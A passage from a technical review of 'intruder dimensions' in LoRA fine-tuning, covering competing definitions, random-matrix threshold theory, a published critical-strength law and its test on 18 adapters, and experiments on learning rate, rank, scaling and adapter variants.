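Part of the difference also reflects how much each model had learned. LoRA's perplexity on the training mixture was 6.10 at rank 4 and 4.77 at rank 896. VeRA and TinyLoRA, which train very few parameters, had unaligned shares below 2%, but their perplexities were about 11.5. Sawada and Goyal conclude that every method that fitted the mixture well put most of its singular value on unaligned directions. The dense model in their spectral analysis is not the one whose perplexity they report, so the comparison with dense fine-tuning isn't matched for how much each model had learned.

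Comparing the updates themselves avoids the problem of vectors rotating among their neighbours in the fine-tuned matrix. Sawada and Goyal measured the overlap between two updates as the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces spanned by their leading $k$ input directions. Rotating vectors within either subspace doesn't change this average. Between dense fine-tuning and LoRA, the overlap was 0.045 at $k = 4$ (0.0008 expected by chance) and 0.094 at $k = 256$ (0.053 by chance). The two methods therefore learned mostly different directions, though they overlapped more than expected by chance. Two LoRA runs that differed in the training penalty had a similarly low overlap of 0.093 to 0.096 at $k = 256$, so low overlap is not specific to comparisons between LoRA and dense fine-tuning.

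### Does the order of the hidden units matter?

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to cosine similarity itself. A simple feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Reordering the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second in the same way changes the singular vectors but not the block's outputs, so a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost anything.

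The first matrix in their example has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its output vectors are (0.40, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.40). Swapping the rows swaps the coordinates of both vectors, and the highest cosine between an old vector and a new one is 0.74. No vector in two dimensions can be an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5, but a permutation of thousands of units could produce many intruders.

The algebra is right, and it matters when one compares two networks trained from different starting points. Fine-tuning starts from $W_0$, and there are good reasons to think that it doesn't reorder the units:

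- **Size.** If the rows of $W_0$ are roughly unrelated and of similar length, permuting all of them changes the matrix by about 1.4 times its own size. Training would have to carry each unit all the way to another unit's place.
- **Rank.** In a square matrix of full rank, swapping two rows is a rank-1 change, and moving $m$ rows takes a rank of at least $m/2$. A rank-16 adapter can therefore move at most 32 units. If a singular vector is spread evenly over 4096 units, swapping 16 pairs leaves it with a cosine of about 0.99 to its old self.
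- **The observed pattern.** A wholesale permutation would scramble all the leading output vectors. After LoRA most of them still match an old one, and after full fine-tuning nearly all do.

Permutation can't explain why low-rank LoRA produces many leading intruders and full fine-tuning produces almost none. The most telling argument is that full fine-tuning can permute every unit, while LoRA's low rank lets it permute only a few.

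### Projecting onto the pretrained subspace

Wang and colleagues, who propose VeFA as a fine-tuning method that avoids intruders, offer a different definition. They take the smallest number $r_0$ of leading singular values of $W_0$ whose squares add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 99%. The matching output vectors span a subspace $S_0$. A unit vector $u$ in the column space of the fine-tuned matrix, which is the set of outputs the matrix can produce, is then an intruder if

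$$\|P_{S_0} u\|^2 < \varepsilon$$

where $P_{S_0}$ is the projection onto $S_0$. In other words, less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the vector's squared length lies in the pretrained subspace. Wang and colleagues state that this definition doesn't change under permutation, because it depends only on subspaces.

Their example contradicts this. The leading direction of the 2 × 2 matrix accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squared singular values, so at the 99% level $S_0$ is the line through the origin and (0.40, 0.91). The leading output vector lies entirely in $S_0$ before the swap, but only 55% of its squared length does afterward.

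A diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 is a clearer case. Swapping its rows moves the leading output vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The new vector is perpendicular to $S_0$, so it is an intruder under the projection definition for any $\varepsilon$. It is not an intruder under the cosine definition, because (0, 1) was already a singular vector. The projection is unaffected only if one permutes the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices together, which also leaves the cosines unchanged.

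The definition would also count the weak directions of $W_0$ itself as intruders. In CLIP ViT-B/16 (an image-and-text model), RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that roughly the top two thirds of the singular directions account for more than 99% of the sum of squared singular values. They also note that pretrained matrices have full rank, so the remaining third have small but nonzero singular values. Those remaining directions are perpendicular to $S_0$, so a 768 × 768 pretrained matrix would have about 256 intruders relative to itself before any training.

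Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing $W_0$ with an approximation that keeps only the leading $r_0$ components. That works for LoRA, whose update can add at most $r$ dimensions outside $S_0$. But even a weak full-rank update fills the entire third of the dimensions that the approximation leaves out. Applied literally to full fine-tuning, the definition would find about 256 intruding dimensions in that matrix, compared with at most 16 for a rank-16 adapter. This would reverse the result of the top-ten count without taking the strength of the directions into account.

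Measuring the size of the part of an update outside $S_0$ is more useful than counting intruders. Wang and colleagues split LoRA's updates to RoBERTa-large on two tasks into parts inside and outside $S_0$. The inside part was consistently larger, but the outside part grew in later layers, especially in the attention query matrices. Layers with many intruders didn't always have a large outside part. The larger inside part is weak evidence that LoRA tends to stay in the pretrained subspace, because an update with no preferred direction would also have about two thirds of its squared size inside.

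### What each measure can distinguish

The definitions can classify the same leading vector of a fine-tuned matrix differently. The table assumes a 768 × 768 matrix, an $S_0$ made up of the leading two thirds of the pretrained directions, and a projection threshold of 0.5.

| Origin of the vector | Best match below 0.5 | Best match below 0.9 | Projection below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | yes | yes | no |
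| Equal mixture of five leading pretrained vectors | yes | yes | no |
| Equal mixture of two neighbouring leading vectors | no | yes | no |
| One weak pretrained vector outside $S_0$, now strengthened | no | no | yes |
| Equal mixture of all the vectors outside $S_0$ | yes | yes | yes |

The projection misses a random direction because two thirds of such a vector's squared length falls inside $S_0$ by chance. It does detect a weak pretrained direction that training has strengthened, which may matter for the model's behaviour but isn't new to the matrix. Counts based on the two definitions therefore aren't interchangeable.

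Projecting onto a much smaller subspace would distinguish a new direction from a mixture of five old ones, which cosine matching can't do. If $S_0$ held only the top 50 of 4096 directions, a random vector would have about 1.2% of its squared length in it, while a mixture of five of those 50 would have all of it.

This ambiguity affects the intruders that full fine-tuning leaves deeper in the spectrum, but not its top-ten result, because those ten vectors pass even the strict cutoff. For LoRA, the intruder that Shuttleworth and colleagues plot in detail has a cosine near zero with every pretrained vector, so it can't be a mixture of only a few of them, though it could be a mixture of very many.

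## The mathematics of when an update creates a new leading singular vector

A new direction becomes a leading singular vector only if its strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the singular values of $W_0$. Mathematicians worked out the rule for random matrices long before anyone compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

### A sufficient condition

In an appendix, Shuttleworth and colleagues give a simple condition for an update to create an intruder dimension. They add $\lambda vv^\top$ to a square matrix $W_0$, where $v$ is a random unit vector. This update stretches $v$ by a factor of $\lambda$, and they expect an intruder dimension if $\lambda$ is greater than the largest singular value of $W_0$.

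The new matrix sends $v$ to $\lambda v + W_0v$. In a high-dimensional space, $W_0v$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so it cancels almost none of $\lambda v$, and the output has length at least about $\lambda$. The old matrix didn't stretch any input that much, so the leading singular vector has to change. A random $v$ is also nearly perpendicular to every pretrained singular vector, so the new leading vector has no close match among them.

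This condition is stricter than necessary because it compares $\lambda$ alone with the largest singular value and leaves out what $W_0$ contributes to the new direction.

### The sharper threshold

The exact threshold comes from the theory of spiked random matrices, which are large random matrices with a few strong directions added. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied a statistical version in which the covariance matrix of $N$ variables is estimated from $N$ samples. Even if all the true eigenvalues are 1, noise raises the largest estimated eigenvalue to about 4. Raising one true eigenvalue $\ell$ above 1 doesn't change the largest estimate until $\ell$ passes 2. Beyond that threshold, the largest estimate separates from the rest and is close to $\ell + \ell/(\ell-1)$, which is 4.5 for $\ell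 = 3$.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, treated a sum of two matrices, which is closer to fine-tuning. Let $W_0$ be a large $n \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/n$, whose singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Add a rank-one update $t\,pq^\top$, where $p$ is its output direction, $q$ its input direction and $t$ its strength. If $p$ and $q$ have nothing to do with $W_0$, then as $n$ grows the largest singular value tends to

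$$\begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } t \le 1 \\ t + \dfrac{1}{t} & \text{if } t > 1 \end{cases}$$

and the squared cosine between the leading output vector and $p$ tends to 0 in the first case and to $1 - 1/t^2$ in the second. The two results agree. Setting $\ell = 1 + t^2$ turns $\ell + \ell/(\ell-1)$ into $(t + 1/t)^2$, and estimated eigenvalues are squared singular values.

The critical strength here is 1, half of what the sufficient condition requires. The extra term $1/t$ comes from $W_0$, which maps $q$ to a random vector of length about 1. The leading singular vectors tilt slightly to include this contribution.

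### One strong direction or 385 weak ones

An update with $t = 1.5$ is smaller than the largest singular value, so it doesn't meet the sufficient condition, but it still creates a new leading singular vector. The largest singular value rises from 2 to 1.5 + 0.667 = 2.167. The new vector's squared cosine with $p$ is 1 − 1/2.25 = 0.556, so the cosine is about 0.75. In 4096 dimensions, the new vector's cosine with the old leading vector is typically only about 0.07, so it is an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5.

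If the same energy (the sum of the squared singular values) is spread evenly over 385 directions, each has a strength of $1.5/\sqrt{385}$, or 0.076, about one-thirteenth of the threshold. The theorem assumes that the number of directions stays fixed as the matrix grows, so it applies only loosely to 385 directions out of 4096. But Weyl's inequality holds for any matrices and limits the change in each singular value to the largest singular value of the update, here 0.076. The top of the spectrum therefore stays below 2.08, and no singular value separates from the rest.

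Spreading the update evenly over three directions is enough to stay below the threshold, with a strength of 0.87 in each. Spreading it over 16 lowers the strength to 0.375. Low rank alone therefore doesn't guarantee an intruder dimension. A LoRA update also has to be large in total or concentrate its strength in a few of its $r$ directions.

### Why the whole spectrum matters

For a general square matrix, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem puts the new singular value at the $z$ that solves

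$$\varphi(z) = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W_0$. The function $\varphi$ is largest just above the top of the spectrum and falls from there. If $1/t$ is greater than that largest value, there is no solution and the update stays hidden. For the Gaussian matrix $\varphi$ peaks at 1, so $t$ has to exceed 1.

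When many singular values are close to the largest one, $\varphi$ is large and the threshold is low. In the extreme case of a random orthogonal matrix, all the singular values equal 1 and the threshold is zero, so even an update of strength 0.1 raises the largest singular value to 1.05. Estimating the threshold from the largest singular value alone would give 1.

The shape of the matrix matters less. A feed-forward matrix in LLaMA2-7B is 4,096 by 11,008. For a Gaussian matrix of that shape whose entries have variance 1/11,008, the threshold is 0.78 and the largest singular value is 1.61, again a ratio of about one half. But pretrained matrices aren't Gaussian. Their spectra have heavy tails and often a few isolated large values, so a useful prediction has to start from the singular values of the actual layer.

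### From random matrices to real layers

Xie and Alanwar made that prediction in *The Intruder Threshold* (July 2026). They start from an exact equation and add one assumption about the update.

**The exact equation.** Let the update be $\theta\,pq^\top$, and let $z$ be a singular value of the new matrix, with output vector $x$ and input vector $y$. By definition,

$$W_0y + \theta(q\cdot y)\,p = zx, \qquad W_0^\top x + \theta(p\cdot x)\,q = zy$$

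Writing both equations along the pretrained singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ and solving for the coordinates of $x$ gives

$$u_i\cdot x = \theta\,\frac{z\,(q\cdot y)(p\cdot u_i) + \sigma_i\,(p\cdot x)(q\cdot v_i)}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

Multiplying by $p\cdot u_i$ and summing over $i$ produces one relation between the unknowns $p\cdot x$ and $q\cdot y$. The same steps for $y$ produce another. Combining them eliminates both unknowns:

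$$\left(\frac{1}{\theta} - X(z)\right)^2 = \Phi_p(z)\,\Phi_q(z)$$

For a square matrix, the three functions are

$$\Phi_p = \sum_i \frac{z\,(p\cdot u_i)^2}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}, \quad \Phi_q = \sum_i \frac{z\,(q\cdot v_i)^2}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}, \quad X = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i\,(p\cdot u_i)(q\cdot v_i)}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

This is a secular equation, and any $z$ above the old spectrum that solves it is a new singular value. The formula for $u_i \cdot x$ also shows whether the new vector is an intruder. The new vector's cosine with an old vector can be large only if the update is partly aligned with that old direction or if $z$ is very close to $\sigma_i$.

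The 9 × 9 example makes a good check. There $p$ and $q$ are the same vector, with a squared cosine of 1/9 with every axis, and the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_i \frac{1}{z - \sigma_i} = \frac{1}{\theta}$$

For an update of strength 1 the solution is $z = 1.67$, the value that a direct calculation gave.

An adapter has $r$ directions rather than one, so Xie and Alanwar use a matrix version of the same algebra. It gives every new singular value and every cosine between new and old singular vectors at any adapter strength. The singular values they measured on real checkpoints satisfied the equation to within about one part in a thousand.

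The exact equation requires the update's cosines with every pretrained direction. To avoid needing them, Xie and Alanwar assume that $p$ and $q$ are in generic position, meaning that they are positioned like random directions. Each squared cosine is then about $1/n$, and the terms in $X$ have random signs and cancel. Both $\Phi_p$ and $\Phi_q$ become $\varphi$, and the equation reduces to $\varphi(z) = 1/\theta$. This is the same condition as for a random matrix, but it uses the layer's own singular values. Non-square matrices need an extra term.

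The assumption can fail badly when the input and output directions are related. In the 9 × 9 example they are identical, so the terms in $X$ all add up, and leaving them out would give $z = 1.37$ instead of 1.67.

**The critical strength.** The threshold of a square layer is $\bar\theta = 1/\varphi(z_0)$, where $z_0$ is a point just above its largest singular value. Dividing by the strength of the adapter's leading direction gives

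$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

Here $s$ is a multiplier on the whole adapter, with $s = 1$ for the adapter as trained. If a layer's threshold $\bar\theta$ is 3 and the adapter's leading direction has strength 2, then $s^* = 1.5$, so the first intruder should appear when we multiply the adapter by 1.5. The threshold depends only on the pretrained weights, but $s^*$ also depends on the strength of the trained adapter.

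A real matrix has a finite list of singular values, and $\varphi$ goes to infinity at each one, so evaluating it exactly at $\sigma_1$ would give every layer a threshold of zero. Xie and Alanwar therefore set the evaluation point to $z_0 = \sigma_1(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the theory doesn't specify. To see how much the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters, they varied it from 0.0001 to 0.03 and divided the highest resulting threshold by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.2 to 2.4 for five of their base models and 3.4 to 4.3 for two others. They had decided in advance to give up if the ratio exceeded 10.

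That limit is loose, because in an infinitely large Gaussian matrix the same change in $\varepsilon$ raises the threshold only from 1.01 to 1.28. With a ratio of 2.2, the choice of $\varepsilon$ could also change a typical prediction by more than the factor of two that their main test allows. They can fairly say that the law has no fitted parameters, but its predictions still depend on chosen parameters, including $\varepsilon$.

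They also had to choose which edge to use as the threshold. The "full edge" starts from the largest singular value, while the "bulk edge" starts from the largest one left after removing any isolated values at the top. They specified both versions beforehand and made the full edge the main one.

### The test on 18 adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256. Four are ordinary language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2). The others are Mamba, which has no attention layers, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and the encoder-decoder FLAN-T5. For each weight matrix, they tried 25 strengths $s$ spanning a factor of 100 and recorded the first strength at which one of the top ten singular vectors was an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5. Nearly two thirds of the resulting 9,840 layer scans come from OLMoE's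 many small expert matrices, but the headline figures average over adapters, and only two of the 18 adapters are OLMoE's.

The prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of layers. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.66, where 1 would mean that both put an adapter's layers in the same order. Both figures exceeded the minimums of 70% and 0.6 set before the scans. The law also separated layers that had intruders at the trained strength from those that had none well, with an average AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the chance that the law ranks a random layer with an intruder as closer to or further past its threshold than a random layer without one.

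These numbers look less impressive beside simpler rules.

| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical strength, full edge | 82% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's median measured threshold, for every layer | 83% | none |
| Largest singular value of $W_0$ in place of $\bar\theta$ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Critical strength, geometric mean of the two edges | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant in the second row does slightly better than the law because the thresholds within an adapter lie close together. It isn't a real prediction, since computing it requires running the scans, and it can't be used to identify which layers are most at risk. The third row is a stronger baseline. It treats the sufficient condition as exact and orders the layers better than the full-edge law does, but it predicts the threshold less accurately. Both rules divide by the same measured adapter strength,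 so part of each correlation reflects which layers the adapter changed most. Xie and Alanwar's only baseline for the AUC is the constant, which scores 0.5 by construction.

The last row is the strongest evidence for the theory. The full edge sets the threshold too high in layers with a few isolated large singular values, because an intruder only has to be among the top ten vectors and can rank below the ones with those values. In OLMo 2's attention output matrices, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the edge of the bulk, and intruders appeared at about a third of the predicted strength. Using the bulk edge raised the average rank correlation to 0.90 but tended to put thresholds too low. Combining the two edges removed most of the error.

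Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the combination then placed 99.7% of layers within a factor of two on six adapters that other people had trained. On adapters from a second batch of runs, which included sweeps of learning rate and rank, it placed at least 97% of layers within that range, and no constant baseline explains this accuracy.

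In the scans, the starting model also made a large difference. With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo 2's layers, 8–17% of those in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral. Mamba has no attention layers, so attention cannot be necessary for intruders to appear. Retraining with other random seeds typically changed the measured thresholds by only about one step of the scan.

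### Real intruders arrive early

Intruders tended to appear at a lower strength than the full-edge law predicted, by a factor of about 1.2 on Qwen2.5 and Mistral and 1.5 on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The prediction was too high on 22 of 24 adapters, including the six from outside. The scan can't be the cause, because it records an intruder only at the next strength it tries, so it can only overestimate the strength at which intruders appear.

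On a subset of 3,992 scans, the median measured threshold was 0.80 times the prediction. Replacing the random-position assumption with the measured cosines of the adapter's leading direction raised this ratio to 0.90. Using whichever of the $r$ directions crossed first then raised it to 0.95, as expected, since an adapter with many directions has many chances to cross early. The remaining gap is smaller than one step of the scan. Including the term $X$ made the predictions worse. Its sign was positive exactly half the time, as for random directions.

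Xie and Alanwar call the early arrival an "anti-alignment bias", which is confusing because it implies that the trained directions avoid the pretrained ones. In the secular equation with $X$ left out, measured cosines can lower the predicted threshold only by making $\Phi_p\Phi_q$ larger, and the largest weights in those sums belong to the strongest pretrained directions. The trained directions must therefore align with strong pretrained directions more than random ones would, though not so closely that any single one counts as a match.

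Wedin's theorem, an older approach, guarantees that leading singular vectors turn only slightly if the update is small compared with the gap between their singular values and the rest. Xie and Alanwar had planned to use it if at least 30% of layers had an update smaller than half the gap, but the update was not that small in any of the 9,840 scans. The gaps are too small, as the Gaussian matrix illustrates. At $n = 4096$, its two largest singular values are typically only a few thousandths apart, so an update at the critical strength of 1 is hundreds of times too large for the theorem. Wedin's bound has to allow for an update that directly mixes two singular vectors with nearly equal singular values, whereas the spiked-matrix threshold describes a typical update.

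### A threshold in the model's representations

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, derive a different kind of threshold. They model tokens as particles that attract one another on a sphere as they pass through the layers, with the same attention head at every layer. Without an adapter, the particles gather at the leading direction of the head's value matrix. They still gather near it with an adapter, as long as the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, plus whatever the update adds along the leading direction, is larger than the rest of the update. The theory describes how representations move and doesn't predict singular vectors layer by layer. In experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on general text jumped when the random low-rank matrices added to the model reached a certain total size, whether their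 rank was 4 or 256. This doesn't fit well with the idea that intruders cause the damage, because at equal total size each direction is about eight times as strong in a rank-4 matrix as in a rank-256 one. For trained adapters, rank did matter. Their input directions also aligned with the leading pretrained direction more than chance would predict, most clearly at ranks 8 and 32. This is consistent with the early appearance of intruders, although Xie and Alanwar point out that the two measurements aren't the same.

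### Five synthetic updates

Trained adapters differ in size, concentration and alignment at once. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar built five artificial updates for each of about 24 weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. All five had the same total size, twice the layer's threshold $\bar\theta$, so an update concentrated in one random direction should produce an intruder at $s = 0.5$.

| Update | What happened |
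|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at a median strength of 0.50 |
| 16 random directions | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One direction, aligned with the top pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
| Many directions, aligned with the top pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
| One direction, aligned with weaker pretrained directions | A new large singular value at about 0.50, but no intruder |

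The first row confirms that the formula works on real spectra when its assumption holds, but it can't show that trained updates satisfy the assumption. The second row tests the effect of spreading the update over 16 directions. Each direction has a quarter of the total size, so if the directions act independently, intruders should appear when the total is four times as large. They appeared when it was three times as large, probably because the first direction to cross the threshold does so a little before the average one.

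In the last row, a pretrained direction becomes the leading singular vector, so crossing the threshold produces an intruder dimension only if the direction is also new.

### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also ran full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same data and number of steps as for LoRA. They measured the spread of each update by its participation ratio, a count of active directions that equals $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The ratio was about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama, which is consistent with the high-rank updates that Biderman and colleagues found after full fine-tuning on code. Xie and Alanwar then removed the part of each update that lay along the leading pretrained directions and measured the strongest remaining direction. Its median strength was 0.005 times the threshold for Qwen and 0.008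 times for Llama. The strength was below the threshold in all 420 weight matrices, and intruders appeared in one of Qwen's matrices (0.5%) and none of Llama's.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast to spread alone, stating that LoRA concentrates "comparable energy" into at most $r$ directions, but their numbers don't fully support this. If an update is spread evenly over 385 directions, each is $\sqrt{385}$, or about 20, times weaker than a single direction with all the energy. An uneven update with the same participation ratio has a stronger leading direction, so spreading can account for a factor of at most 20. On Qwen the shortfall is a factor of 200, which leaves a factor of 10 unexplained. The same calculation for Llama leaves a factor of about 7.

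Even if the whole Qwen update were concentrated in one direction, it would reach at most 10% of the threshold. The rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on instructions was much closer. Its median layer had to be strengthened 3.8 times to produce an intruder, which puts its leading direction alone at roughly 22% of the theoretical threshold, after allowing for intruders appearing before that threshold. The full update was therefore probably smaller in total as well as more spread out, though much of it may instead have lain along the leading pretrained directions, which the measurement leaves out. These figures are medians over layers, so the calculation is approximate.

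Full fine-tuning sometimes produces the larger update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which full fine-tuning changed the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did, although the total for full fine-tuning includes embedding and output layers that LoRA left untouched. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a total drift 1.75 times as large after full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 as after rank-1 LoRA. Which method moves the weights further seems to depend on the training setup, including the learning rate.

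Even if Qwen's full update were as large as LoRA's, spreading would still keep it below the threshold. A rank-16 adapter's total size is at most four times the strength of its leading direction, so LoRA's total size here is at most about 0.9 of the threshold. An update of that size spread evenly over 385 directions would have a strength of about 0.045 of the threshold in each, more than 20 times too weak to create a new leading singular vector.

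## Training experiments: learning rate, scaling, rank and adapter design

Training choices affect the strength an adapter reaches but not a layer's critical strength, which depends only on the layer's pretrained weights. In experiments that varied several of these choices one at a time, the learning rate and the scaling factor had the largest effects.

### Learning rate

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI with LoRA at rank 8 and changed only the learning rate. After five epochs the models had similar test accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had far more intruder dimensions. Models trained at rates below the tested range learned more slowly and had trouble reaching the same accuracy. People usually choose a learning rate for speed and accuracy, which favors high rates. The tutorials for the PEFT library use 0.001 or more.

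Xie and Alanwar ran a wider sweep on Mistral-7B, training rank-256 adapters on mathematics problems for 1000 steps with $\alpha = 2r$. They recorded the share of weight matrices with at least one intruder dimension.

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

The share of layers with intruder dimensions jumps between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002 because layers within an adapter have similar thresholds, so a modest increase in strength pushes most of them past their thresholds at once. The median layer acquired its first intruder at 0.65 times the trained strength with a learning rate of 0.0002, and at 1.49 times with a rate of 0.0001. Halving the rate therefore made the adapter about 2.3 times weaker relative to the threshold.

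A drop of more than a factor of two is plausible because the update is a product, $BA$. If halving the learning rate halves $B$ and leaves $A$ close to its random starting values, $BA$ shrinks by half. If $A$ consists mostly of learned changes and both matrices are halved, $BA$ shrinks to a quarter of its size.

The learning rate of 0.0002 also seems to have been too high for Mistral at this rank. Halving it lowered perplexity on the task from 1.427 to 1.318 and raised the GSM8K score from 64.6% to 68.8%, though the GSM8K gain could be noise with 500 test problems. The 91% therefore comes from a run that was not at its best learning rate, but the run at 0.0001 still had intruders in more than a quarter of the matrices.

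Learning rates are not always comparable between studies that use different batch sizes. On Google's Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate rose from 0.0002 with 16 examples per step to 0.0011 with 128. Shuttleworth's team used 16 examples per step, and Xie and Alanwar used 64.

### Rank and scaling

At a fixed learning rate of 0.0002, higher ranks gave Mistral-7B more intruders.

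| Rank | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 8 | 49% |
| 32 | 61% |
| 64 | 66% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 91% |

Xie and Alanwar also compared ranks 16 and 256 on twelve more base models. The share was higher at rank 256 in ten and zero at both ranks in the other two. This seems to contradict the RoBERTa results, where intruders appeared at ranks up to 16 and mostly vanished at rank 64.

The learning rate can explain the conflict, because Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it 64-fold between rank 1 and rank 64 to keep its product with $\alpha$ fixed. In Mistral, raising the rank 32-fold, from 8 to 256, increased the strength of the adapter's leading direction only 1.6-fold, from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold. Doubling the learning rate had a larger effect. If RoBERTa responds at all similarly, a 64-fold cut in the learning rate would far outweigh any effect of rank.

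The RoBERTa series is therefore poor evidence that a high rank prevents intruder dimensions. The LLaMA2-7B model at rank 2048 had none and is better evidence, but it is a single model.

In RoBERTa, fixing $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to $2r$ made intruder dimensions reappear at high ranks, with similar task accuracy. The updates also became more concentrated. At rank 768, their effective rank was above 100 with $\alpha = 2r$ and below 50 with $\alpha = 8$. This seems odd at first, because a smaller $\alpha$ reduces the adapter's multiplier, $\alpha/r$, which falls from 2 to 1/8 at rank 64.

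The learning rate may again be responsible. If Shuttleworth's team kept the same product of $\alpha$ and learning rate in these runs, the rate at rank 64 was 0.0003, or 16 times higher than with $\alpha = 2r$. Adam moves each trained entry by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. After $k$ steps in a consistent direction, $B$ has entries of about $k\eta$ and $A$ has moved by about $k\eta$ from its starting values $A_0$, so the update scales as

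$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\, k\eta\,(A_0 + k\eta)$$

The part with $A_0$ depends on $\alpha\eta$, which is the same in both sets of runs. The other part comes from the change in $A$ during training and depends on $\alpha\eta^2$, which is 16 times larger with $\alpha = 8$. On this account, the extra intruder dimensions appear because $A$ moves further from $A_0$.

The comparison is imperfect because the fully fine-tuned models, which don't use $\alpha$, scored 86.2% on MNLI in one set of runs and 87.5% in the other. Either some other setting also changed, or accuracy varies by about a point from run to run.

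Rank-stabilized LoRA (rsLoRA) sets the multiplier to $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$, so it shrinks more slowly as the rank grows. With $\alpha = 2r$ and $r = 64$, the multiplier is 16 instead of 2. When Xie and Alanwar changed only this, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 66% to 96% in Mistral and from 1% to 66% in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's apparent resistance to intruders under the usual recipe therefore depends on the size of the multiplier.

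### Training only B

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether training both LoRA matrices affects the number of intruder dimensions. They set $A$ to a random matrix whose singular values all equal 1, froze it, and trained only $B$. This sharply reduced the number of intruder dimensions among the leading singular vectors of RoBERTa-base.

Their explanation is that multiplying two matrices exaggerates the unevenness in each one's singular values. Suppose $A$ and $B$ both have singular values of 3 and 1, and their strong directions line up. The product then has singular values of 9 and 1. If $A$'s singular values are instead both 1, the product keeps $B$'s values of 3 and 1. Training both matrices therefore tends to produce one dominant direction, the kind that crosses the threshold.

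Freezing a random $A$ probably reduces intruder dimensions by making the update weaker or more evenly spread. It also fixes the update's input directions at random, but that can't explain the drop, because a random direction readily produces an intruder dimension if it is strong enough. To justify comparing this setup with ordinary LoRA, Shuttleworth et al. cite earlier work in which training $B$ alone performed nearly as well.

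*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared several fine-tuning methods, including Asymmetric LoRA, which also freezes a random $A$. As expected from the earlier experiment, Asymmetric LoRA produced relatively few intruder dimensions when used to fine-tune RoBERTa-base to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

### Other adapter designs

Many variants of LoRA change how the adapter starts or how it trains. Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with four of them, using the default settings of each:

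- **AdaLoRA** gives some weight matrices a higher rank than others.
- **LoRA+** uses different learning rates for $A$ and $B$.
- **PiSSA** starts the adapter from the leading singular vectors of $W_0$ instead of from random numbers and zeros.
- **VeRA** freezes two random matrices and trains only vectors that rescale their outputs.

All four methods produced intruders, though the variants tended to have very few at rank 64. PiSSA had many. LoRA+ had almost the same counts across cutoffs as ordinary LoRA at rank 1. Shuttleworth's team had expected LoRA+ to produce fewer because they thought it effectively lowers the learning rate. Cadenhead and colleagues instead describe it as raising the rate for $B$ by a factor of 2 to 16. Whether LoRA+ trains faster or slower than LoRA depends on which of the two rates is kept at its usual value, so one can't predict its effect on intruders from the method's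 name alone.

PiSSA moves the top pretrained directions out of the frozen matrix and into the adapter, so training can rotate them freely, with no frozen copy remaining. This could explain PiSSA's high intruder count, even though artificial updates aligned with those directions never produced intruders in Xie and Alanwar's experiments.

The learning rate could also have inflated PiSSA's count. Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B and tuned the rate for each. The best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of one another, but PiSSA's best rate was about 10 times lower than LoRA's. The best rates for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, two other variants that start from special directions, were about 18 times lower than LoRA's.

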